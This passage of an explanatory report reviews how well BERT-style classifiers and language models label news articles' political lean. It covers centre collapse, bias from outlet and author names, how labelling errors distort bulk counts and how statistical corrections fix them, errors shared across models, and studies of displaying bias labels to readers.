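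In the leave-one-in test, each model was trained on up to 2,000 texts from one dataset and tested on that dataset and all the others. The best model was POLITICS, a variant of BERT with extra training on political news. Across the seven datasets with a centre class, its F1 averaged 0.811 on the dataset it had been trained on and 0.464 on the rest. Random guessing would give about 0.33. The other three models averaged between 0.36 and 0.39 on datasets they hadn't been trained on, which is hardly better than guessing.

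Classifiers that anyone can download have the same problem. One that was trained on political statements written by GPT-4 scored 0.99 on those statements but 0.43 on Baly and colleagues' news articles, even though it only had to choose between left and right.

In the leave-one-out test, Volf and Simko trained on nine datasets and tested on a tenth, repeating this until each had been left out once. They had dropped two of the 12 datasets because those shared too many articles with others. After tuning, POLITICS averaged 0.641 on the left-out datasets and DeBERTa large, a bigger model, averaged 0.662. Training on varied data clearly helped, although both models still did much better on datasets they had trained on.

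However, these averages overstate how well models sort news into left, centre and right, because half of the datasets contain no centre texts, which makes them easier to classify. Volf and Simko's results look different when split by type of dataset.

| Left-out datasets | POLITICS, average F1 | DeBERTa large, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Five with only left and right | 0.74 | 0.82 |
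| Five with a centre class | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Four news collections with a centre class | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DeBERTa large has the best overall score only because it does so well on the easier datasets. For three-way labels on news, POLITICS is the better choice, and a buyer should expect an F1 of about 0.56. That figure may be slightly high, because Volf and Simko used some texts from each left-out dataset to decide which saved version of the model to test, which a news site with entirely new material couldn't do.

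Volf and Simko then trained DeBERTa large on all ten datasets, and it averaged 0.872 on unseen texts from those datasets. They say that only future datasets, or examples written for the purpose, can show how well the model performs on material from outside the ten.

### Nine language models and centre collapse

Large language models were trained on far more text than BERT, so they might make fewer errors on articles from an unfamiliar outlet. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' collection, split equally between left, centre and right. They gave each model the headline, the text and a few worked examples.

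Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48.0% correct. GPT-5 got 47.5%, and Ministral 3, a small open model, got 33.5%. Guessing would give 33.3%. Kennedy and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a result gets from chance (0) towards perfect agreement (1). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is

κ = (0.480 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.22

so the best of the nine models covered about a fifth of the distance.

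The most common problem was centre collapse, which means choosing "centre" too often. All the commercial models did this, and the ones that did it least were among the most accurate. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible, because it makes models more likely to use cautious language. This is plausible, but they did not compare versions of the same model with and without such training, and in their conclusion they state the link more firmly than their evidence allows.

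The labels could also be responsible. In this collection, a plain news report from a left-rated outlet usually counts as left. A model that calls it centre has arguably described the text correctly, but its answer counts as wrong. Kennedy and colleagues also found that the commercial models, except DeepSeek, largely agreed with one another. This fits the explanation, because random mistakes wouldn't produce such agreement, though the models could also agree if they were all too cautious in the same way.

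Kennedy and colleagues also had the models write short summaries of 1,000 articles, some faithful and some deliberately slanted, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label them. It labelled 95.3% of Grok 4's left-slanted summaries as left and 83.4% of its right-slanted ones as right. For Grok 4's faithful summaries, its labels matched the original article's label only 44.2% of the time. Gemini could evidently detect deliberate slant, but many of the original articles may have had little slant to detect.

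Newer models have done better on articles that people had read and rated. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* combines two 2026 models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and tests them on 2,923 articles rated by Braghieri and colleagues' experts. Together, the models reached a macro-F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Kennedy and colleagues' test. The models and prompts differ between the two tests, as do the labels, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from better labels. The neutral class in the Qwen and Gemma test can also include non-political articles, which are easier to classify.

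Centre collapse did not go away, though. The precision and recall figures in the study imply roughly these totals:

| Lean | Articles, according to the experts | Articles, according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,148 | 816 |
| Neutral | 1,148 | 1,519 |
| Right | 627 | 588 |

The classifier used "neutral" about a third too often, mostly in place of "left". Labels inherited from outlets can't explain this, because the experts judged each article on its own text. So centre collapse is probably a real weakness of the models, which outlet-based labels exaggerate.

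### Why the Penn system's results look so much better

Haider and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older model than any of these, on the 50 articles that the three doctoral students had scored. GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The average correlation between lean scores was 0.756 for two students and 0.800 for GPT-4o and a student.

With only fifty articles, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.602 to 0.875 for the students and from 0.682 to 0.890 for the model. Haider and colleagues correctly call the two results statistically indistinguishable, but a test this small could easily miss a real difference. The articles were also spread evenly over the range of lean, which makes the task easier than it would be in daily use.

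They also ran the same prompt five times on 50 articles. The lean scores had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs, and 35 articles got exactly the same score every time. This consistency matters because readers couldn't rely on a label that kept changing for the same article. But as Wenzel Neves and colleagues point out, a model can be consistently wrong, so the result isn't evidence of accuracy.

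The average scores for whole publishers provide stronger support. Haider and colleagues compared them with the results of two earlier studies that used quite different methods, one of them based on crowdworkers' ratings, and found R² values of 0.946 and 0.976 (1 would be a perfect fit). The system therefore seems to rank large publishers correctly, even if some of its article scores are wrong.

These results differ from Kennedy and colleagues' mainly because the two teams counted different things as the right answer. For example, an outlet that AllSides rates as left might publish ten plain reports about a budget vote, which both the model and readers who don't know the source score between −1 and +1. The model would have done very well by the Penn team's standard, but by Kennedy and colleagues' it would have made ten mistakes, all of them examples of centre collapse.

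The two teams also used different measures. Correlation shows whether the model and the raters put articles in the same order, but a model can get the order right and still place the articles too close to the middle. In this invented example, the correlation is a perfect 1.

| Article | Raters' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −2 |
| B | −2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | +2 | +1 |
| E | +4 | +2 |

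If scores from −1 to +1 count as neutral, as they do on the Penn website, the raters scored one article as neutral and the model scored three. A correlation of 0.800 therefore doesn't rule out centre collapse in the Penn system.

The Penn team asked the better question for a site that wants to label articles, because the site's readers will want to know about the article in front of them. Kennedy and colleagues' result mostly shows that language models are bad at reproducing AllSides' ratings from the text alone. There is still no test like the Penn team's that uses several hundred articles, in the proportions found on a real homepage, and reports a confusion matrix as well as a correlation.

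### Lean labels on war reporting, and stance labels on policies

*An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* shows what can go wrong when nobody checks the models' labels against human judgements. Three models labelled about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles related to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, published from 2020 to 2024, as left, centre or right. Gemini and DeepSeek were deliberately given no definition of these words. It is not obvious which label would be correct for a report on a missile strike in Kyiv, for example. Stance labels, such as for or against the Israeli government, Hamas or Russia, would have suited the subject better.

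The models gave very different answers. These are the shares for the BBC's Ukraine coverage after the war began:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.5% | 83.9% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 53.7% | 13.2% |

The models' labels even shifted in different directions. The centre share of the BBC's coverage rose after the war started when Gemini labelled it, but fell from 64.0% when DeepSeek did. The study concludes that Western media moved to the left after the wars broke out, but BERT's labels for the Guardian's Ukraine coverage moved to the right. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell which model was most accurate, so the conclusion is not well supported.

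Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) had already found this kind of disagreement in *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers*. They set out to run 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries through four chatbots, and the chatbots rated the articles' political orientation very differently.

Models seem to do better when asked about a specific target. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, two people labelled 200 web documents as supporting, rejecting or neutral towards each of eight policies, such as expanding environmental protection. GPT-5.4-mini scored a macro-F1 of 0.81 against their labels. Difficulty varied by policy. Agreement between the annotators (kappa) was 0.887 on environmental protection but only 0.483 on restrictive financial policy. The model's precision was also highest on the environment, at 85%, and was lowest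 on law and order, at 69%.

The lean test used different documents, so the 0.81 and the 0.73 aren't strictly comparable. Still, a narrower question is easier for people to check. Two stance labels could also record that an article about Gaza condemns both Hamas and the Israeli government, which a single lean label can't.

### When the label depends on who is speaking

A language model can judge the same text differently when only the named author changes. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with different authors named, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

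When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of models. When it attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.18% over all topics and by 24.43% on politics and international relations. In one case, DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a person from China.

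Germani and Spitale measured agreement with statements attributed to people and AI models, not newspapers, so their results don't prove that the words "Fox News" would move a lean label to the right. But language models have plenty of information about outlets, which could have this effect. Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked three open models to rate 47 American and German outlets by name, without showing them any articles, and the ratings agreed closely with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. One of the models, GPT-OSS, sometimes mentioned AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in its written reasons, so their ratings were presumably in its training data.

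A language model that sees an outlet's name could therefore judge an article by the outlet's reputation instead of the article's content. BERT had the same problem, but it is harder to notice here because the model also writes a convincing paragraph about the text. This is a good reason for the Penn team to remove publishers' names before scoring.

Language models may also have a political lean. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that all three models' ratings of American outlets were closer to the views of the centre-left than to those of other political groups, while the pattern for German outlets was more mixed. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* looks for a cause in the training data. In six collections of training text, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 6.3 to 1. The models' positions on eight policy issues also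 correlated strongly with those in their training data (0.88 on average). A language model did the counting, which is a little circular, but a separate count of news sites in three of the collections gave a similar result.

It is less clear how this affects the labels. A model that has read mostly left-leaning text might treat mildly left-wing language as normal and label it neutral. AllSides describes the same tendency in liberal readers. That would fit the results from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which found 75% of the right-leaning news articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. But the left-leaning articles in that test may also have been milder than the right-leaning ones, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out political bias in GPT-4o's ratings or their human raters'.

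### Tests a buyer should demand

A news app or auditor who is thinking of buying a classifier should ask for evidence from material like their own. A single accuracy figure from the vendor is close to useless, since so much depends on where the test articles came from. DeBERTa large averaged 0.87 on datasets it had trained on and 0.66 on datasets left out of its training. These tests would expose most of the known problems:

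- Test the classifier on outlets that were absent from its training data, and on articles published after the training ended. Use several dozen outlets, because with only 12 a few unusual ones can change the result. Remove duplicates first, since public datasets often share articles.
- Have people from both left and right rate the test articles without seeing the outlet or the classifier's label, and report how well they agree with each other. If two careful readers agree only 75% of the time, a classifier that claims 95% has probably learned something other than what they are judging.
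- Ask for the full confusion matrix, on articles in the proportions the classifier will meet in use, next to the score of a program that always picks the most common label. This is the quickest way to see centre collapse, and whether it affects one side more.
- Use enough articles. If a classifier is right about half the time, a test on 50 articles has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 500 articles it is about 4.
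- Change the name of the outlet or author, leave everything else alone, and count how many labels change. Then swap the parties in a set of invented articles, so that a Republican senator attacks a Democratic bill instead of the reverse. The scores should swap sides as well.
- Put in some football reports and recipes to see whether the filter catches them.
- For a language model, reword the prompt several times and report the worst result as well as the best.

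The buyer should keep the test articles private and rerun the tests whenever the vendor changes the underlying model. Haider and colleagues warn that the commercial models they use may be withdrawn, and that a replacement could make new scores inconsistent with old ones. A newspaper might then appear to move left or right even though its coverage had not changed.

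## What labelling errors do when applied to millions of articles

Services and researchers usually use labels in bulk, to count articles or fill feeds, so it matters which categories a classifier confuses as well as how often it is wrong. For example, two classifiers might each label an invented archive of a million articles, of which 30% are truly left, 50% centre and 20% right. The table gives the percentage of articles in each true category that each classifier labels left, centre and right.

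| True lean | Classifier A (left / centre / right) | Classifier B (left / centre / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 70 / 25 / 5 | 35 / 60 / 5 |
| Centre | 15 / 75 / 10 | 5 / 92 / 3 |
| Right | 10 / 30 / 60 | 5 / 70 / 25 |

### Good totals from bad labels

Classifier A produces these counts:

| True lean | Labelled left | Labelled centre | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (300,000) | 210,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
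| Centre (500,000) | 75,000 | 375,000 | 50,000 |
| Right (200,000) | 20,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| All articles | 305,000 | 510,000 | 185,000 |

A labels 705,000 articles correctly (210,000 + 375,000 + 120,000) and 295,000 wrongly. Yet the shares it reports, 30.5% left, 51% centre and 18.5% right, are close to the true ones because its mistakes almost cancel. For example, it misses 90,000 left articles but wrongly labels 95,000 others as left. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) explains that good labelling requires few mistakes, whereas good counting only requires the mistakes in each direction to be equal.

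Classifier B suffers from centre collapse:

| True lean | Labelled left | Labelled centre | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (300,000) | 105,000 | 180,000 | 15,000 |
| Centre (500,000) | 25,000 | 460,000 | 15,000 |
| Right (200,000) | 10,000 | 140,000 | 50,000 |
| All articles | 140,000 | 780,000 | 80,000 |

B labels 61.5% of articles correctly, only nine percentage points fewer than A, but it labels 14% of the archive left, 78% centre and 8% right. That puts the partisan share at 22%, when it is actually half. If an auditor used A one year and B the next, partisan news would seem to have more than halved when nothing had changed. B also shrinks the gap between left and right from 10 percentage points to 6 but raises the ratio of left to right from 1.5 to 1.75, so the auditor could report either a smaller leftward tilt or a larger one.

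B's error rate is realistic. It would score 51% on a test with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, slightly more than the best model in Kennedy and colleagues' test.

Hopkins and King (2010) warned in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that even a very accurate classifier can miscount the articles in a category. Suppose 50,000 articles in an archive of one million are about immigration, and a topic classifier correctly labels 95% of those and 95% of the rest. It finds 47,500 of the immigration articles but wrongly adds 47,500 others, so it reports 95,000, almost twice the true number.

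### A balanced quota that isn't balanced

Suppose a curator wants equal numbers from both sides and picks 100 articles at random from those that B labels left and 100 from those it labels right.

Truly left: 100 × 105,000 ÷ 140,000 + 100 × 15,000 ÷ 80,000 = 75 + 19 = 94

Truly right: 100 × 10,000 ÷ 140,000 + 100 × 50,000 ÷ 80,000 = 7 + 63 = 70

The other 36 or so are centre articles. The feed has about four left articles for every three right ones, although its own statistics show 100 of each.

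B's error rate is the same for both sides here, with 5% of left articles labelled "right" and 5% of right articles labelled "left". But the archive contains more left articles, so more of them are mislabelled, and they go into the smaller "right" pool. With A's labels, the same quota would give about 77 left and 71 right articles, which is much closer to balance, though the other 52 of the 200 would be centre articles.

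### Correcting the totals

If people check a random sample of the articles, an analyst can estimate how often B gives each label to each kind of article and work backwards from its totals. Call the unknown true shares L, C and R. B's rates then give these equations:

labelled left: 0.35L + 0.05C + 0.05R = 0.14

labelled right: 0.05L + 0.03C + 0.25R = 0.08

all articles: L + C + R = 1

Since C + R = 1 − L, the first equation becomes 0.05 + 0.30L = 0.14, so L is 0.30. The second equation then becomes 0.03C + 0.25R = 0.065. Since C + R = 0.70, this reduces to 0.22R = 0.044, so R is 0.20 and C is 0.50. The analyst has recovered the true shares even though the classifier's estimates were badly wrong. Inverting the confusion matrix does the same calculation for any number of categories.

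In practice the analyst has to estimate the rates. A sample of 1,000 articles would contain about 200 right-leaning ones, so the estimated share of these that B labels "right" could easily be three percentage points off. If the analyst measured 22% instead of 25%, with the difference going to centre, the corrected share of right-leaning articles would be 23% instead of 20%. The problem gets worse as the classifier gets weaker, because the last step divides by the difference between how often B labels right-leaning articles "right" (25%) and how often it does this to centre articles (3%). Here the difference is 0.22, but if the two rates were equal, the analyst would have to divide by zero. Damke and Hüllermeier note that noisy estimates can even produce shares below zero or above 100%, in which case analysts usually look for the possible shares that fit best.

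The correction adjusts the totals but not individual labels, so it doesn't help a reader or a feed that relies on the label of a single article. The analyst learns that 180,000 of the 780,000 articles B labelled centre are really left, but not which ones. Relabelling a random 180,000 of them as left would be wrong about 77% of the time.

### Adding machine labels to a human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct a total by subtracting the error found in the sample:

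corrected share = machine's share in the archive − (machine's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose B labels 8.5% of a 1,000-article sample "right" and people label 20.3% of it that way. B labels 8% of the full archive "right", so the corrected share is 8 − (8.5 − 20.3) = 19.8%.

The analyst could also ignore the machine and use only the 1,000 human labels. The original method can do worse than this when the machine's labels are poor, according to *PPI++* (2023), which introduces a version that gives poor labels less weight. In the invented archive, the 95% margins of error for the share of right-leaning articles would be:

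| Method | With classifier A | With classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | ±2.48 points | ±2.48 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.36 points | ±2.52 points |
| *PPI++* with the best weight | ±2.10 points | ±2.35 points |

At best, A's million labels are worth about 400 more human labels, and B's are worth about 110. An auditor who has a mediocre classifier and needs only a single total may do better to spend the money on more readers.

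Design-based supervised learning is more useful for comparisons, such as whether one publisher's articles lean further right than another's. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, choose which articles people check and record each article's chance of being chosen. For each checked article they calculate

corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ chance of being checked

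When each article has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked by a person, each mistake found counts 1,000 times, to stand for the articles nobody checked. If the program predicts "right-leaning" (1) and the person disagrees (0), the corrected value is 1 − 1,000 = −999. This makes no sense as a label for that article, but the corrected values average out correctly over the archive. Analysts can also check more articles from small publishers, as long as they record each article's chance of being checked.

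Some correction is clearly needed. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on 37 labelling tasks from published research. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and some models did so more than 65% of the time when classifying ideology or framing. By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the prompt, the researchers could also reverse 68.3% of the real differences, so an auditor who wanted a particular result could probably get it the same way.

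Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections brought false positives down to the expected level, but the share of real effects that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets. Design-based supervised learning usually did better, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than human labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

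These corrections also assume the human labels are right, which is doubtful when trained readers disagree about an article's lean. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) sends some of the checked articles to an adjudicator and adds a second correction for the coders' mistakes. If the adjudicators share a political bias, the corrected totals will still reflect it.

### Random and systematic error

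Averaging many scores cancels out most random error, which is as likely to push a score left as right, but not systematic error, which keeps pushing scores the same way. Suppose a model scores articles from −5 to +5 and is typically off by 2 points at random. Its average will typically be off by 0.2 for 100 articles and by only 0.02 for 10,000. If the model also scores every article half a point too far left, its average for a million articles will still be half a point too far left, but the tiny margin of error will make it look more reliable.

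Running the same model repeatedly doesn't remove systematic error. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four language models label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The models labelled every statement without a party name and then with each of four names added. Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's made it 15.9 points less likely. In an earlier experiment, only these two parties' names had affected human coders' labels, but the models' labels also changed with the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. Taking the majority label from ten runs brought the models' labels no closer to the human coders' overall.

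A party's name can be informative, because "a modern and objective immigration policy" may mean different things to the Greens and the Freedom Party. Some of the changes may therefore have been correct. But a comparison of the parties based on these labels would partly measure their reputations.

Voting can even make centre collapse worse. Imagine three models with B's error rates whose mistakes are completely independent. Each labels a right-leaning article "right" 25% of the time, so at least two of them do so only 16% of the time:

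3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.16

Majority voting raises the chance of a "centre" label from 70% to 78%. Voting helps only when each voter picks the correct label more often than any other.

### Errors on one topic, style or small outlet

Totals can be correct even when errors fall mostly on one kind of article. For *Beyond the Link* (2025), Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues had two people decide whether 1,140 news pages visited by readers in five countries were political. The two disagreed most about pages on the economy, health and education. If a filter rejects borderline health stories, nobody measures their lean, so an audit could miss a slant in health coverage. Wrongly labelling articles as political weakens later findings. If a tenth of the "political" articles in a study were really recipes, which teach readers nothing about politics, the average benefit of reading one would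 look about a tenth smaller.

Writing style can also affect how a model labels a text. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) tested five fairly small or old models on tweets and posts from a debating site. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the post was written in simple language. For Mistral, the gap reached about 40 percentage points. If news classifiers behave the same way, they could mislabel an argument in a tabloid but correctly label the same argument in a broadsheet.

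The evidence on dialect is weaker. Dubreuil and colleagues list a link between African American English and opposition to Donald Trump among their main findings, but only one of the five models showed it, and the effect was small. They had only 339 tweets that another program had identified as being in that dialect, so the test could not establish or rule out a small effect.

Labelling errors are easiest to overlook in small outlets. Suppose a local newspaper published 2,000 of the million articles, all of them centre, and the classifier labelled every one "left". The share of the archive labelled "left" would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, and a random sample of 1,000 articles would include about two from the newspaper. Correcting the newspaper's figure with A's average error rates would increase the error, giving 154% left-leaning articles. Judging a single outlet requires a sample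 of its articles labelled by people.

### When parties and issues change

Corrections of this kind still work when the mix of articles changes, provided the classifier mislabels each type of article at the same rates as before. For example, right-leaning articles may become more common before an election.

Corrections for labelling errors fail when the errors change. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev warn that estimates can suffer when the meaning of language changes between the training texts and the new ones. Damke and Hüllermeier call it concept drift when the same text should get a different label. An election can cause this for the Bangla labels "government-leaning" and "government-critical" by changing who governs.

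Suppose right-leaning writers in the invented archive start supporting tariffs, a position that classifier A learned to associate with the left. A now labels 20% of right-leaning articles as left, 40% as centre and 40% as right, instead of 10%, 30% and 60%. The archive's true shares are still 30% left, 50% centre and 20% right.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 50% | 20% |
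| A's new totals | 32.5% | 53% | 14.5% |
| Totals corrected with last year's error rates | 32.9% | 54.8% | 12.3% |

The outdated correction makes the result worse because it enlarges the drop in "right" labels, as if right-leaning articles had really become less common. Analysts therefore need to check a new random sample regularly, especially after an election or when a new issue dominates the news. They can't simply reuse old samples, because raters may also have changed their minds about what counts as left or right.

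### When many services make the same mistake

A reader who doubts one service's label can check another's, but this helps much less if both services use the same model. Classifier A fails to label a right-leaning article "right" 40% of the time. If three services all used A, they would all miss the same article 40% of the time, compared with 6.4% (0.4³) if they used different classifiers with the same error rate and independent mistakes. In the archive, all three would miss 80,000 articles instead of 12,800.

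*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation but leave society worse off, because they all fail on the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. A publisher that several services label as extreme could lose readers in the same way, and wrongful removals could spread from platform to platform.

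Using different models helps only partly, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli estimated how many independent opinions a panel of nine models was worth. The models came from seven developers and had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The formula is

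effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. However many similar models joined, it could never exceed about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

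Some of this agreement may reflect the difficulty of the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two models can succeed on the easy items and fail on the hard ones without influencing each other, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how researchers account for difficulty. Kohli accounted for it using how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and found that it explained little of the agreement. But items that people find easy may still be hard for models. The cause matters for building a better panel, but a reader comparing labels sees the same wrong answer either way.

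Neither study tested political labels, and *Two Wrongs, No Right*, an audit of three small open models on tweet-labelling tasks, found that models do not always err in the same direction. In Kennedy and colleagues' test of political lean, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 agreed less with each other and with the commercial models than most of the commercial models agreed with one another. A service that wants a second opinion should therefore choose a model that makes different mistakes from the first, and it needs human labels to identify one.

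Shared errors also limit a method that needs no human labels. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) estimate the error rates of three or more models from the pattern of their agreement. The method allows some texts to be harder for every model, but it assumes that measurable features of the text account for all the errors the models share. Egami and Shin recommend mixing model families and prompts, and they provide tests that can detect some violations of the assumption. A sample labelled by people is safer for political lean, because several models are known to overuse "centre".

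Services that use the same rating list can also share its mistakes. If AllSides misjudges a small newspaper, Freespoke may show its users the wrong label, and researchers may apply that label to every article from the newspaper in a training set. A classifier trained on those articles could learn the mistake and still score well on a test that uses the same ratings. AllSides, Freespoke and the classifier would then all give the newspaper the same label, but that label would come from a single judgement by AllSides.

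## Showing political labels to readers

A correct label can still mislead readers if they misunderstand what it means, which depends largely on how the site displays it. Labels might make people read more critically, or might just help them find articles from their own side. There is some evidence for both effects, but mostly from different kinds of label.

### Five ways to display political lean

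The simplest design is a badge showing the outlet's political leaning, such as the "From the Center" label on Newsweek's story about Brit Hume. It takes a second to read and gives people a rough idea of where an unfamiliar outlet stands, but it doesn't show the leaning of the article itself.

Ground News puts a bar on each story that shows how the outlets covering it divide into left, centre and right. The bar can mislead if the service tracks more outlets on one side than the other. Suppose it tracks 600 left-rated outlets and 300 right-rated ones, and a tenth of each group reports a minister's resignation. The left part of the bar will be twice as long as the right part, which makes it look as if right-wing outlets were burying the story. A bar that counts outlets also gives a small blog as much weight as a national newspaper. It doesn't measure accuracy either, so a false rumour that spreads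 equally on both sides will have a balanced bar.

AllSides also places headlines from left, centre and right outlets side by side. If one outlet writes about "tax relief" and another about a "giveaway to the rich", readers can see the difference. But they can't tell how typical each headline is of its side, and the layout may lead them to think that every story has three sides of equal merit.

Other designs highlight the wording. *Newsalyze* (Hamborg, Zhukova and colleagues, 2020) presents a news reader that marks a person's name green where a sentence portrays them positively and red where it portrays them negatively. Small charts beside the headlines add up these portrayals. In April 2018 coverage of the Iran nuclear deal, the charts showed that HuffPost portrayed Donald Trump rather negatively and Breitbart portrayed him very positively. Highlights give readers something specific to disagree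 with. However, they can't mark a fact the writer left out, and a red mark doesn't show whether the criticism was deserved.

The Penn team's Media Bias Detector is a dashboard that charts how many articles each publisher ran on a topic and colours them by lean or tone. Users can narrow the topic from politics to the 2024 election to the horse race. A second page shows which publishers covered each major event and which facts they included. Duncan Watts, who directs the lab behind it, told The Pennsylvania Gazette (2024) that his team had considered a name like "Media Observer" because "we just count things". The dashboard can show patterns that aren't visible in any single article, but only people interested enough to open it will see them. Some of the experts who tried it wanted to see the articles behind the charts so that they could check the labels.

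### Do labels make readers more critical?

Labels that point to particular words seem to help a little, while labels of political side mostly don't. Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively*, 2022) gave 985 Americans a biased article about abortion or gun laws, without naming its source. They randomly added any combination of three aids: a warning about biased news before the article, highlights on biased phrases with short explanations, and a left–right scale after the article showing AllSides' rating of the source. Participants rated the article on fairness, trustworthiness and three similar qualities.

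After allowing for the other factors, the highlights accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in these ratings and the warning for about 0.9%. The left–right scale had no significant effect on the ratings. Readers evidently noticed the scale, because it made liberal articles seem more liberal and conservative articles more conservative, but they didn't conclude that the articles were less fair. The match between an article's politics and the reader's own accounted for much more of the variation, 11%, and none of the aids reduced its effect. Readers' opinions on abortion and guns hardly changed.

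All the articles in this experiment were biased, so the results can't show whether the aid improved people's judgement or just made them distrust everything.

*Enhancing Media Literacy* describes a stricter test. In its first experiment, 470 people rated 23 sentences, with highlights on the ones that experts or a program had classed as biased, and then rated 23 new sentences without highlights. A control group saw no highlights. Across both rounds, the experts' labels raised accuracy by 0.42 standard deviations and the program's by 0.23. On the new sentences alone, the gain from the program's labels was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. It is therefore uncertain whether automated labels improve people's accuracy once the labels are removed.

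The second experiment, with 846 people, used whole articles and included labels for phrases typical of the left or right. These political labels helped people pick the more biased of two articles while they were on the screen (70.8% chose correctly, against 62.7% without them). But people who had trained with them did slightly worse when they later searched an unlabelled article for bias. That article was about the launch of a space telescope, so these readers may have been looking for partisan phrases when the bias took another form. Training with labels on biased phrases improved people's performance on the same article.

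*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) compared six designs for labelling media bias. The 214 American participants read nine short statements about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, either with one of the designs or with no label. They then marked the biased words in six unlabelled statements about abortion. The F1 scores measure how closely their choices matched those of three researchers.

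| Design | What it showed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Share of biased words, described as low, medium or high | 0.526 |
| Highlights | The biased words themselves | 0.510 |
| Trust shields | A score combining the outlet's extremeness and the share of biased words | 0.488 |
| Sentiment scale | Shares of positive, negative and neutral sentiment | 0.474 |
| Political scale | AllSides' rating of the outlet | 0.446 |
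| Plain bar | Share of biased words, without a description | 0.430 |
| No label | Nothing | 0.427 |

People who had seen no labels found 25% of the biased words, compared with 37% for those who had trained with highlights and 38% for those who had used the gauge. Neither group that had used these labels had a meaningfully higher share of wrong choices. The political scale had no significant effect. The plain bar made statements seem less biased, perhaps because readers took a bar one-third full as a sign of low bias when nothing explained that this was a high score.

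Each group had only about 30 people. The improvements in F1 for the gauge and the highlights would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing six designs at once, so the ranking is tentative. Here too, both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones in statements that matched their own politics.

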